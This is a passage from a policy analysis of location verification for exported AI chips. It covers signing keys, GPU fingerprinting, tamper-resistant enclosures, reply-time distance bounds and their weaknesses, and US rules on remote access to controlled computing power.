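The gap matters because the H100 and H200, which are among the models smugglers have moved, are Hopper chips. A mandate that relied on Fleet Intelligence as it stands would produce no signed proof of identity for these chips. The H100 prototype suggests that the obstacle is engineering work rather than a missing key. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (December 2025) reported that Nvidia was examining whether it could extend its location feature to Hopper and Ampere.

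Proving which chip is answering is harder with Ampere chips. If a chip already holds a secret key, its maker can safely send a new one in an update by encrypting it so that only that chip can read it. Without a protected key already on the chip, the owner may be able to read the new one as it arrives. The 400 A100s in the Florida case were Ampere chips.

Nvidia's certificates authenticate only Nvidia's products, so other makers' chips would need separate arrangements. Avellar and Grunewald name AMD beside Nvidia as a company that could send out the update and set up landmark servers. AMD would have to place the keys, issue the certificates and publish the firmware values for its accelerators, and Amazon and Microsoft would have to do the same for the chips they design. The makers could share a message format, since Nvidia's network chips already attest through SPDM, an industry standard (described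 in Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*). O'Gara and colleagues warn against fitting any scheme too closely to the chips that dominate today. For custom chips that stay in their designer's own data centres, the company statement that the Act permits may make remote attestation unnecessary.

A software update would not reach every chip sold. The chip's generation must support attestation, its owner must install the software, and the data centre must let it communicate with the outside. The Act would not cover chips that stay where they are, so the owner of an existing Hopper cluster might never have to update. Chips already smuggled into China are the least likely to be updated, because their holders have strong reasons to refuse.

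### If someone extracts the key

The method described so far assumes that the private key stays secret. O'Gara and colleagues explain that an owner who can read the key and load it onto another chip can have that chip answer the landmark servers from a different place. The reply would be fast and would have a valid signature and a genuine certificate. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting this key the main security issue for on-chip location checks.

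Chip security has usually protected an owner's data from outsiders, but in location verification the owner is the suspect. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) write that Nvidia's confidential computing is not designed to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. They cite Nvidia's own white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur's *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025). They present key extraction as a possibility and do not report that anyone has extracted a key from an AI chip.

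Extracting a key generally requires possession of the chip, a well-equipped laboratory and specialist knowledge. This would rule out most shell companies, but not necessarily the organisations that end up with the chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that some of the equipment is getting cheaper, partly because chipmakers need similar tools to find faults in their products. But chips are also growing more complex, which makes the relevant parts harder to find.

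The damage depends on how much effort a smuggler needs to extract each key. One extracted key lets someone impersonate one chip. If each extraction took three days, one laboratory would need more than 80 years to extract the keys of the 10,000 chips in the Malaysian example, which would deter most smugglers. If a flaw shared by every chip of a model exposed the keys through software, each additional key would take almost no effort. The worst loss would be the maker's signing key, because whoever held it could issue certificates for chips that do not exist.

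The maker can revoke a certificate, and a landmark server would then reject the key. But this works only if somebody knows the key has been lost, and replies signed with a stolen key look the same as genuine ones. Two machines answering with the same identity would reveal the theft, but a smuggler can avoid this by keeping the real chip off the network. If the maker suspected a flaw across a whole model, it could revoke every certificate for that model, but honest owners' chips would also fail their checks until the maker issued new keys. After a large loss of keys, a government would therefore have to choose between accepting replies it could not trust and suspecting thousands of law-abiding data centres.

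### Recognising a chip by its physical traits

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips without relying on a key. Manufacturing leaves small differences between chips of the same model, and software can measure them. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) used differences in speed between the parts of a graphics chip to tell apart devices with identical hardware through an ordinary web browser. The paper was concerned with online tracking, but the ability to identify individual chips is useful for export control.

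The method makes the chip's many processing blocks race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip and serves as the fingerprint. The program also takes a random number, called a seed, which determines the delays in the race, so that each seed produces a different fingerprint. Otherwise, the holder could save a single fingerprint and send it again after moving the chip. The maker would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before selling it. A landmark server would later send one unused seed and compare the chip's response with the record.

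Tee and Happel tested this on 24 Nvidia H200s rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. Eight of every ten runs served as the maker's record and the other two as later checks. A check counted as correct if the closest fingerprint on record belonged to the same chip. Single runs were correct 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 97.3% to 99.5%. When the test used the better match from two runs, it was correct every time, with an interval from 98.5% to 100%. In a further test on eight chips, 16 seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

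This is good evidence that H200s differ measurably, but 24 chips is a small sample. They form 276 pairs, while 10,000 chips form about 50 million, and some of those pairs will be much more alike. Even if the single-run error rate stayed the same, one round of checks would misidentify about 120 of the 10,000. The test also did not cover transport, restarts or temperature changes. Every exported chip goes through at least the first two, and Tee and Happel list stability as further work.

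Alpay and Alpay (2026) provide some evidence on stability in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, using a different fingerprint based on memory delays. They kept one RTX 5090, a gaming card, under full load for six hours, and its pattern typically varied by only 0.025% of the average delay. Their method distinguished the RTX 5090 from a workstation card with 100% accuracy, but they concede that this does not show whether it can separate chips of the same model. They also argue that a fingerprint stops a holder from having a second machine answer in the chip's place. That is true only if the holder cannot store the pattern and replay it, which is why Tee and Happel's seeds matter.

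Speed is a more serious problem for location checks. One run of Tee and Happel's program takes about 2.9 seconds, and the landmark server must allow for that time when it judges distance. A holder who found a way to run it 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal in optical fibre to travel an extra 2,900 km each way, more than the distance from Johor to Shenzhen. Timing a quick signed reply and requesting the fingerprint separately would not solve this, because the two answers could come from different machines.

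The protocol also assumes that nobody can predict a chip's fingerprint without the chip. Tee and Happel say that establishing this would take repeated attempts to break the system, and that chipmakers' inside knowledge would help greatly. As a fallback, they propose keeping many different fingerprinting programs, some of them unseen, so that a chip holder who had defeated the known ones could still be caught by a new one.

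Recording fingerprints would also take up factory time. Daily checks over five years would use 1,825 seeds. At eight recordings per seed, as in the test, the maker would have to run the program on each chip for nearly 12 hours before selling it. Monthly checks would cut that to under half an hour. Chips already in the field have no factory record, so someone would have to record their fingerprints later, perhaps while the chips' keys could still be trusted to identify them.

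Unlike the physical remedies, fingerprinting is software, so the Act's rule against mandating physical changes to hardware would not block it.

### Enclosures and secure processors

Physical protection aims to stop attackers from extracting the key. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several levels of protection that are often confused in everyday usage. Tamper-evident measures let an inspector see quickly that an attack has happened, but do not prevent it. Tamper-resistant measures make an attack require more resources than some attackers have. Tamper-respondent measures react to an attack, for example by erasing the keys when someone opens the case. O'Gara and colleagues reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker could defeat.

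A tamper-evident seal is probably the cheapest of these, but it works only if someone inspects it. Until then, a chip whose key had been extracted could keep passing remote checks. An enclosure that erases the key when opened would make the chip fail its next remote check, without an inspection. Some commercial security modules, the small devices that banks and others use to protect keys, already erase keys this way.

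Adapting the idea to AI chips raises several difficulties. The chips draw hundreds of watts, and an enclosure must let the heat out without leaving an opening for tampering. Technicians also need to reach failed parts. If the sensors need electricity, they may stop working while a smuggler is moving the chip, so designers would need backup batteries or an enclosure whose physical structure generates the key. False alarms could also be expensive. If each chip's enclosure misfired once in 10,000 days, a 10,000-chip data centre would lose one chip's key per day on average.

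O'Gara and colleagues say that anti-tamper methods have not been tested extensively on high-performance AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators among the proposed solutions and credits them to Happel, who works at TamperSec. He therefore has some professional interest in the claim that keys are vulnerable, though O'Gara and colleagues share the concern.

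A more ambitious proposal places a separate secure processor next to the AI chip, inside a protective enclosure, to do the signing. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. Building the protection into new accelerators would take longer, because changes to a chip's design can take several years to reach production. In the meantime, makers would keep selling large numbers of chips without it.

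Replacing older chips would gradually help. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI accelerator lasts about three years, so a better-protected generation could displace most of an older one within a few years of its release. If the maker had fixed the weakness, anyone who had learned to extract keys from the old model would have to start again. The Commerce Department would first assess stronger mechanisms around the end of 2028. The rule against mandating physical changes would still apply then, so the department would need the chipmakers' agreement, or its existing licensing powers, to get enclosures or secure processors into exported servers.

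## Measuring how far away the chip is

A valid signature shows which chip sent a message. To locate that chip, a checker needs a measurement that the chip's holder cannot easily falsify. The main candidates are satellite positioning, a lookup of the chip's internet address, and the timing of its replies. Most proposals use timing, which is by far the least precise of the three but the hardest to fake.

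### Satellites, internet addresses and reply times

A GPS receiver works out its own position from satellite signals and reports it. Brass and Aarne put its usual accuracy at 3 to 100 metres, enough to tell one data centre from the next. But satellite signals often cannot penetrate the buildings that house AI chips, and the chips sit in metal racks amid radio interference, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out. The owner could run a cable to the servers from an antenna on the roof, but a dishonest owner could send false signals through it, because civilian GPS signals are easy to imitate. In 2013 researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used false signals to steer a yacht off course, and the ship's instruments registered nothing unusual. Receivers that resist spoofing exist, but they typically need several antennas or a gyroscope,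 which would be hard to fit on a crowded chip.

An internet-address lookup works indoors. It estimates the chip's location using a database that matches blocks of addresses to places. The holder can defeat the lookup by sending the chip's traffic through a proxy or a virtual private network (VPN), which relays it under a different address. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, an expired draft submitted to the body that sets internet standards, calls such lookups "easily spoofed". Brass and Aarne cite a demonstration of this kind of attack that cost less than $120. Lookups that also use nearby wifi networks or phone masts can be accurate to within 50 to 500 metres, but the chip would need an antenna, and the signals are no more trustworthy.

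| Method | Precision | Inside a data centre | What it takes to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | About 3 to 100 m | Often no signal without a rooftop antenna | A transmitter costing about $200 |
| Internet-address lookup | 50 to 500 m at best, with wifi or phone masts; coarser from the address alone | Works | A proxy or VPN |
| Reply timing | About 10 to 1,000 km | Works if the firewall lets the queries through | A faster route than the checker allows for, control of a landmark server, or the chip's secret key |

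A position accurate to three metres is of little use for export control if a shell company can fake it. Timing also suits chips already in use, because it needs no antenna.

### From a reply time to a distance

The time that a landmark server measures has three parts: the query's journey to the chip, the chip's work on the reply, and the reply's journey back. Call the straight-line distance *d*, the signal speed *v*, the chip's processing time *p* and the round-trip time *T*. Each leg takes at least *d*/*v*, so:

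*T* ≥ 2*d*/*v* + *p*, and therefore *d* ≤ *v*(*T* − *p*)/2

The landmark server can safely set the unknown *p* to zero, because that can only increase the estimated distance. The bound becomes *d* ≤ *vT*/2, so the chip is somewhere inside a circle of that radius around the server.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds about 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance. In a vacuum, light travels about 300 km per millisecond, so each millisecond adds about 150 km. Brass and Aarne write the fibre formula with the one-way time, as *D* = *T* × 200. The bound holds even if the signal takes an indirect route or the two legs take different times, because detours and congestion can only lengthen the total.

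The time a chip takes to prepare its reply adds to its measured distance. One millisecond makes the chip look up to 100 km farther away than it is, or up to 150 km if the calculation uses the speed of light in a vacuum. Tee and Happel's fingerprinting program, which runs for 2.9 seconds, would add 290,000 km to the circle's radius, more than seven times the Earth's circumference, unless the server allowed for the program's expected running time.

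A signature is much quicker. *AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that signing takes less than a millisecond or a constant time. It proposes measuring the network delay separately by sending ordinary pings, which need no proof of identity, to the site where the chip is supposed to be. The signed reply should then take only slightly longer than the ping. This corrects for congestion at the time of the check, but any machine at the site can answer an ordinary ping. A holder with the chip in Shenzhen could delay the ping replies from Johor until they took about as long as the signed reply.

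There is a better way to keep the signature out of the timed exchange, which cryptographers call a distance-bounding protocol:

1. Before any timing starts, the chip and the landmark server agree on a fresh secret key for this session. The chip signs the agreement with its permanent identity key, however long that takes.
2. The server sends an unpredictable random number and starts its clock.
3. The chip combines the number with the session key in a short calculation, which can take microseconds, and returns the result.
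4. The server stops its clock, does the same calculation and compares the answers.

A correct answer requires the session key, which only the chip that signed the agreement should hold. The quick answer therefore proves the chip's identity as reliably as the slow signature does. A microsecond of processing adds only 100 metres to the radius.

Like the identity key, the session key must stay where the host server's processor cannot copy it. The total also includes the time this processor spends relaying messages to and from the accelerator.

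The chip could start the exchange instead. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building programmable safeguards into AI hardware, points out that a chip could then measure its distance from the landmark server without identifying itself to the server. It could later prove only that it was in an allowed area, which would suit owners who want to reveal nothing more. But the verifier would have to trust the clock beside the chip, which the holder can tamper with, rather than only the server's clock, as it does when the server keeps the time.

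### Johor, Taipei and Gdansk

If a chip declared in Johor replies to a landmark server in Singapore in 2 milliseconds, it must be within 200 km of the server if the signals travelled by fibre, and within 300 km even if they travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least about 26 milliseconds to reply by fibre, or 17 at the vacuum speed. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply in under 13 milliseconds rules out Hainan too.

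The chip in Johor can therefore pass comfortably even with a slow signature and a roundabout route. But the circle also covers Singapore and Indonesia's Riau Islands, so the 2-millisecond reply does not show that the chip is in Johor.

Elsewhere the margin is much smaller. The table gives the shortest possible reply time from some places where a controlled chip should not be, assuming no processing time. A legitimate chip must reply faster than the time listed for a place to rule that place out.

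| Landmark server | Forbidden place | Approximate distance | Fastest reply by fibre | Fastest reply at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
| Osaka | Shanghai | 1,360 km | 13.6 ms | 9.1 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Taipei | Fuzhou | 250 km | 2.5 ms | 1.7 ms |
| Gdansk | Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

For a chip in Gdansk, the method usually cannot rule out a location in the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. For that, the chip would have to answer a server in Gdansk in less than a millisecond, and producing the signature alone might take that long. If the chip's internet provider sent local traffic through Warsaw, the query and the reply would each travel at least 560 km, and the circle would have a radius of about 560 km, which covers the whole exclave. A server in Warsaw would not help, because the cities of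 Gdansk and Kaliningrad are almost equally far from it.

A smuggler could exploit this by declaring chips at an address in Gdansk and running them in Kaliningrad, since their replies would fit both addresses. A landmark server inside the declared data centre could reveal the false address, because a chip in the same building could answer in a small fraction of a millisecond. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also says that closer landmarks give better precision. But the owner of the building could move the server along with the chips, so somebody else would have to guard it, or other landmark servers would have to time it as well.

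### Tokyo and Shanghai, measured from Osaka

Brass and Aarne tested the fibre bound on average ping times between data centres, collected by the company WonderNetwork. They imagined a Japanese company that buys a controlled chip and either installs it in Tokyo or resells it to a restricted company in Shanghai. The nearest landmark server is in Osaka.

The one-way time from Tokyo to Osaka was 4.665 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka. It was therefore judged implausible that the chip was in China. From Shanghai, the one-way time was 24.24 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 4,848 km of Osaka. That area includes Japan and much of China, so the chip could be in China, and an investigation would be warranted.

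The two results are far apart because the ordinary route from Shanghai is slow. The round trip took 48 milliseconds, over three times the minimum for a straight fibre. The Tokyo result is narrower than it looks. The closest corner of China, where its border meets those of Russia and North Korea, is about 960 km from Osaka, less than 30 km outside the circle. Another 0.3 milliseconds on the round trip would have put it inside, and a signature could easily take that long. (Part of North Korea was inside the circle already. Brass and Aarne dismiss this because North Korea has so little connection to the global internet.)

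The case study shows that ordinary network delays can distinguish Tokyo from Shanghai. It did not use an AI chip, so it did not measure how much time a real chip would add.

### The H100 prototype and other tests

Little has been published about the H100 prototype. Avellar and Grunewald and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund both report that timing has worked on the chip, but neither describes the design, the distances tested, the processing time or how often the prototype was wrong. Their reports support the claim that an H100 can take part in a timed exchange, which was already likely given its attestation features. The Commerce Department cannot use them to estimate how many legitimate chips in Malaysia would fail a check.

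Nvidia has built its own version. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, a Reuters report from December 2025, describes optional software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official compared its accuracy with that of other internet-based location services. Such services can be accurate enough to choose a website's language, but nobody designed them to catch smugglers. The comparison also doesn't show how well the software works when a chip's holder tries to mislead it.

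*CPV* (2015), by Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, reports more detailed tests on ordinary computers. The method uses three servers that form a triangle around the computer's claimed location. The servers measure the delays between all four machines and treat them as lengths. If the computer is inside the triangle, the three smaller triangles it forms with the servers add up to the area of the large one. If it is outside, they add up to more. Delaying the replies to cheat makes the total larger still, which counts against the claim.

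The test ran on PlanetLab, a research network, using machines in the United States and Canada. It rejected 1,749 of 1,803 false claims (97%) from machines more than 200 km from where they claimed to be. The smallest triangle that worked reliably had the same area as a circle with a radius of about 400 km. That would be adequate in the middle of Brazil but useless on the Polish coast, where one corner of a good triangle would probably have to be in or beyond Russian territory. Cheaters in the test could use VPNs and manipulate delays, but the test used North American internet links, which are better than most.

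Other methods estimate a position using many servers at once. IAPS's implementation plan cites a 2022 study by Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz that achieved a median error under 100 km in Europe with 80 landmark servers drawn from a network of 3,500 machines. A 2024 study by Peiyao Sheng and colleagues reached similar precision in the United States with 450 servers. Under excellent conditions, some recent algorithms have a median error below 10 km.

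A median error of 100 km means that half the estimates miss by more, and some may miss by several hundred. It also measures the error of a best guess at the chip's position, not the radius of a circle that the chip must be inside. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that timing locates a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). That is reasonable as an average estimate with plenty of servers nearby, but guaranteeing it would require a round trip of 0.8 milliseconds, which few chips outside the landmark server's own city could achieve.

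### Slowing a reply

A holder can easily delay a chip's replies, for example by sending them on a long detour, but under the distance bound this only makes the circles larger. The area where all the circles overlap still contains the chip's true position, however many servers take part and whichever replies the holder slows.

Adding delay can help a cheat if the regulator accepts any reading consistent with the declared site. A chip in Kaliningrad can then pass as one in Gdansk by answering slowly enough that the reading is consistent with both cities. Delay can also mislead methods that estimate the most likely position, because a cheat who slows the replies to some servers more than others can shift the estimate to another region. Brass and Aarne cite a 2010 study by Phillipa Gill and colleagues in which such attacks moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of avoiding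 detection.

A time limit deals with slow replies. If the chip takes longer than a set number of milliseconds to answer, for whatever reason, it has not been shown to be outside the forbidden area. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators assume the worst when a reply is unusually slow. AI Frontiers adds that a very wide circle of possible locations, which might cover most of the world, would itself be a warning sign. At fibre speed, a signal can reach any point on Earth and return within 200 milliseconds, so a reply that takes that long does not narrow down the chip's location.

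A time limit on replies makes it pointless to cheat by delaying them, but honest owners with poor connections can also miss it. How officials handle these late replies is a matter for the enforcement process.

### Private lines and faster signals

Making replies faster is harder and more dangerous. A smuggler can lease dark fibre, which is installed but unused cable, and send the chip's replies along it to avoid the queues and detours of the public internet.

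Whether this works depends on the speed the checker assumes. Abdou and colleagues cite an estimate that internet traffic typically travels at about four-ninths of the speed of light in a vacuum, or about 133 km per millisecond. At that speed, each millisecond of round-trip time adds about 67 km to the radius. Assuming this speed gives the checker smaller, more useful circles.

If a straight private fibre connected a chip in Shenzhen to a landmark server in Singapore, the reply would take 26 milliseconds. At 67 km per millisecond, the chip would appear to be within about 1,740 km of Singapore. Hainan is 2,000 km away, so the chip would seem to be outside China. A cable up to about 2,900 km long would give the same false result. If the checker assumed fibre speed instead, the radius would be 2,600 km, Shenzhen would be on its edge, and the chip would fail.

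Dark fibre therefore defeats a bound that assumes ordinary internet speeds, but not one that assumes the speed of light in fibre. Brass and Aarne estimate that one strand costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or about $7,800 to $117,000 a month between Kaliningrad and Gdansk, though leasing a line across that border may be difficult at any price. It is doubtful that the same rates apply to undersea cables, but if they did, a line covering the 1,600 miles from Shenzhen to Singapore would cost $160,000 to $2.4 million a month. One strand could carry the replies of every chip in a cluster, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would pay $16 to $240 a month per chip. Some large companies and most governments already have suitable lines.

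This undermines the common assumption in research on locating computers that a cheater has no private network much better than the public one. Brass and Aarne found no calculations of how much time such a network would save.

Radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, which is faster than signals travel in fibre. A chip using such links could therefore be farther away than a bound of 200 km per millisecond allows. Brass and Aarne doubt that this would be practical, because the equipment that passes the signal between fibre and radio adds its own delay. They also suggest that internet providers' logs and route-tracing tools might expose an unusual path. A determined government might still manage it, but a bound of 300 km per millisecond would hold even then, because no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum.

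### A compromised landmark server

This method assumes that the landmark servers report accurate times. An attacker who controls one can make it report any response time, such as a false 2 milliseconds for a chip in Shenzhen. The physical bound doesn't protect against this because the measurement itself is wrong.

A check that needs only one quick reply is especially vulnerable, since one false report is enough to clear the chip. Readings from other servers may not expose the false report. For example, an honest server in Taipei, about 800 km from Shenzhen, might receive a reply in 12 milliseconds, which places the chip within 1,200 km. That contradicts the report from Singapore, 3,250 km from Taipei. But the holder can delay replies to Taipei until the radius calculated from them reaches Singapore. Delay doesn't help the holder on its own, but it can make a false measurement look consistent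 with the others.

The obvious defence is to require the chip to reply quickly to two or more nearby servers under separate control. Methods that combine many servers can also tolerate some bad ones. Sheng and colleagues designed theirs to stay accurate when a fraction of the servers report false results. Brass and Aarne report research in which, without such protection, an attacker who controlled a third of the servers shifted a computer's apparent position by about 700 km.

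An attacker can interfere with a server without taking it over completely. O'Gara and colleagues list attacks on its clock, floods of traffic that knock it offline, and manipulation of the measurements used to set its assumed speeds. An internet provider that cooperates with the attacker would make several of these easier. Servers inside China would give more precise readings, but Brass and Aarne warn against putting them there because Chinese state agents could access the hardware. IAPS proposes running the measuring software in a protected part of the server that can prove the software has not been changed.

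### What the strict bound costs honest owners

No line can be faster than the vacuum bound, but using it makes the circles 50% wider than at fibre speed. Many legitimate chips then can't be shown to be outside a forbidden country. After moderate experimentation with real ping times, Brass and Aarne thought this would happen often, "perhaps even in more than 50% of cases".

In the paper's Tokyo example, the chip's one-way signal time is 4.665 milliseconds. That puts it within 933 km of Osaka at fibre speed, or within 1,400 km at the speed of light in a vacuum. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so at the vacuum speed the chip fails the location check although it never left Japan.

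The failure rate depends heavily on where the landmark servers are. If signals travel at four-ninths of the speed of light, the vacuum bound gives a radius 2.25 times the chip's true distance from the server, so a chip 400 km away appears to be within 900 km. A chip should pass the strict test at that speed if the nearest forbidden territory is more than 2.25 times as far from the server as the chip is. At fibre speed, the factor is 1.5, but real routes can be much slower. Traffic between Tokyo and Osaka covered only about 86 km per millisecond, which makes the factor about 3.5.

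The strict bound has almost no drawback for a chip in Johor, with a server across the strait and Hainan 2,000 km away. For a chip in Tokyo, a server in Tokyo would probably solve the problem. In Taiwan, the server must be much closer to the chip, and in Gdansk even a server in the same city may not help. A single failure rate for the whole world therefore means little. The estimate of more than half comes from a limited experiment with existing servers that had not been positioned to check chips.

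A regulator could also use both speeds. Chips that pass at the vacuum speed need no further attention. Those that pass only at fibre speed would be safe to accept unless the holder had a radio or laser link, which is implausible for a small reseller. Chips that fail at both speeds would need another check, probably from a nearer server. The regulator would require a pass at the vacuum speed only from buyers with the resources of a government. It should not relax the standard to ordinary internet speeds, because a well-funded shell company could afford a leased line.

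### Placing and calibrating the landmark servers

The number of servers needed depends on how precisely they must locate the chips. Brass and Aarne estimate that several dozen would be enough to show that chips are outside restricted countries. Western Europe, Africa, Australia and the Americas would need only several each, because they are far from China and Russia. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of South-East Asia, one server might cover only a single large city. AI Frontiers estimates that good accuracy worldwide would take fewer than 500 servers. Telling whether a chip is in China does not require that many.

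At any site chosen for a landmark server, a normal reply must produce a circle whose radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest forbidden territory. Planners can test this before installing anything by measuring the delays from candidate sites to the data centres likely to hold controlled chips. Map distances are a poor substitute for these measurements. Brass and Aarne found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far.

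IAPS's plan recommends renting servers from cloud companies, in data centres that connect directly to the internet providers that chip owners use. Cloud companies' private networks can add artificial delay. In countries with less developed networks, a provider may send domestic traffic abroad and back, which makes a nearby chip appear to be in another country. The plan also recommends especially dense coverage around Taiwan and along the border between North and South Korea.

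Each check should use several queries. The plan sends about 20 and keeps the fastest reply. Congestion can slow a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows, so the fastest of the 20 is the least distorted measurement. Keeping only the fastest does not weaken security, because the distance bound holds for each query separately.

Calibration, which means working out how far a signal normally travels in a given time, can shrink the circles further. In the method IAPS's plan adopts, the landmark servers time messages to one another. Because the true distances between the servers are known, these timings can be used to draw a curve of the greatest likely distance for each delay, with about 95% of the observations below it. The servers must recalibrate regularly because routes change.

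In the other 5% of observations, the true distance was greater than the curve allows. Some ordinary connections are fast enough to make a computer look closer than it is, even without a leased line, and a smuggler would look for one. The curve is useful for estimating where a chip probably is and for noticing when it has moved. Using it to declare a chip outside China would bring back the weakness that the physical bound was meant to remove. O'Gara and colleagues also point out that it is still unclear how accurate location estimates can be near the countries under export controls, and the European and American tests do not settle this.

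For sites near a border, IAPS's plan and O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding satellite positioning with authenticated signals, such as those of Europe's Galileo system. A receiver can check that these signals really come from the satellites. The owner would have to install an antenna. The chip would also need a secure clock nearby, because otherwise a smuggler could record genuine signals in Gdansk and play them back in Kaliningrad. Neither the antenna nor a closer landmark server helps if the owner has cut the data centre off from the internet, as some do for security, because a chip there cannot answer a remote query.

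## Combining remote checks with inspections

A timing check works only on a chip that is switched on, connected to the internet and running the right firmware. Even then, it shows where the chip is but not who is using it. Export officials therefore need other ways to check chips that cannot reply and to identify the users of those that can.

### What a remote check misses

Chips in transit or storage have no power, so a timing check would miss any diversion between export and installation. C4ADS traced 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and landmark servers could not have located them on the way. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments they thought likely to be diverted to China. A tracker works only until someone finds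 it, and officials must already suspect a shipment to plant one, so trackers suit investigations more than routine checks.

Chips can spend much longer in storage than in transit. Nvidia says that warehouse visits located most of Megaspeed's missing chips. If those chips were still in boxes, no remote check could have confirmed they were there. A regulator could limit how long chips go unchecked by setting a deadline for each chip's first reply to a remote check, perhaps 60 days after delivery, and inspecting the warehouse of any buyer who needs longer.

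The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, cites the on-site audits that the bill permits as a way to check data centres that are air-gapped, or cut off from the internet. An exemption from remote checks would attract smugglers, so owners who claim it should expect more inspections than others.

Older chips without the update cannot take part in remote checks. Nvidia's software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to company figures in Hardwareluxx's *KI-Chip-Exporte*, a German news report. But Nvidia plans to require it only of neoclouds outside the United States, so a university or manufacturer that runs its own servers would not have to install it.

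A landmark server cannot distinguish a chip in Shenzhen whose new owner has blocked its connection from a broken chip in Johor, and some chips will break in normal use. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a US research centre, where about 0.45% were replaced each year. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would lose 45 a year, or about one every eight days. One silent chip is therefore weak evidence of diversion, but 500 that stop replying in the same week would need explaining.

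### Chips rented to a forbidden user

A chip that never leaves Johor passes every location check, even if its operator rents it to a Chinese laboratory over the internet. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes this one of its main objections to the Act, because a chip in Singapore could be serving a US company's customers or an intermediary with ties to China.

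Restricted buyers probably rent a large amount of computing power. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote access "a path of least resistance" for them. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that renting supplies two-fifths of China's AI computing power. Together with Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips, this would mean China gets about twice as much computing power from renting as from smuggling, though the two estimates have different sources and may not be comparable.

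An interim final rule from the Commerce Department took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send controlled chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo.

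The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulators' measure of computing speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation by TechCrunch that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. Linked data centres, which share work over a network, count as one. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites. Those chips could answer many users' questions, but they would be poorly suited to training one large model, because they would need to exchange data constantly.

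The rule also applies when the use of a chip changes after export. If a Malaysian operator installs chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it then needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Operators who were already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

Compliance depends on what suppliers and operators know about their customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers belong to the restricted group. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's own customer checks. If the data centre cannot or will not provide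 enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. This should discourage careless sellers, but it is less effective against shell companies, which are set up to give plausible answers to such questions.

The rule also has gaps. It does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see. ChinaTalk's guests warn that Chinese companies could move their rentals from Johor to data centres in Northern Virginia, because the rule does not apply inside the US.

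Its legal basis may not hold either. BIS previously advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. An operator facing a penalty could cite both facts in court. The rule may also change, since BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

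Checking compliance requires looking at the operator's customers. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors examine how much computing capacity a cloud company has given each customer, which they rate as moderately effective. Location checks could help these auditors. If 10,000 chips in Johor respond to landmark servers but the operator's invoices account for only 7,000, an auditor has reason to ask who is using the other 3,000.

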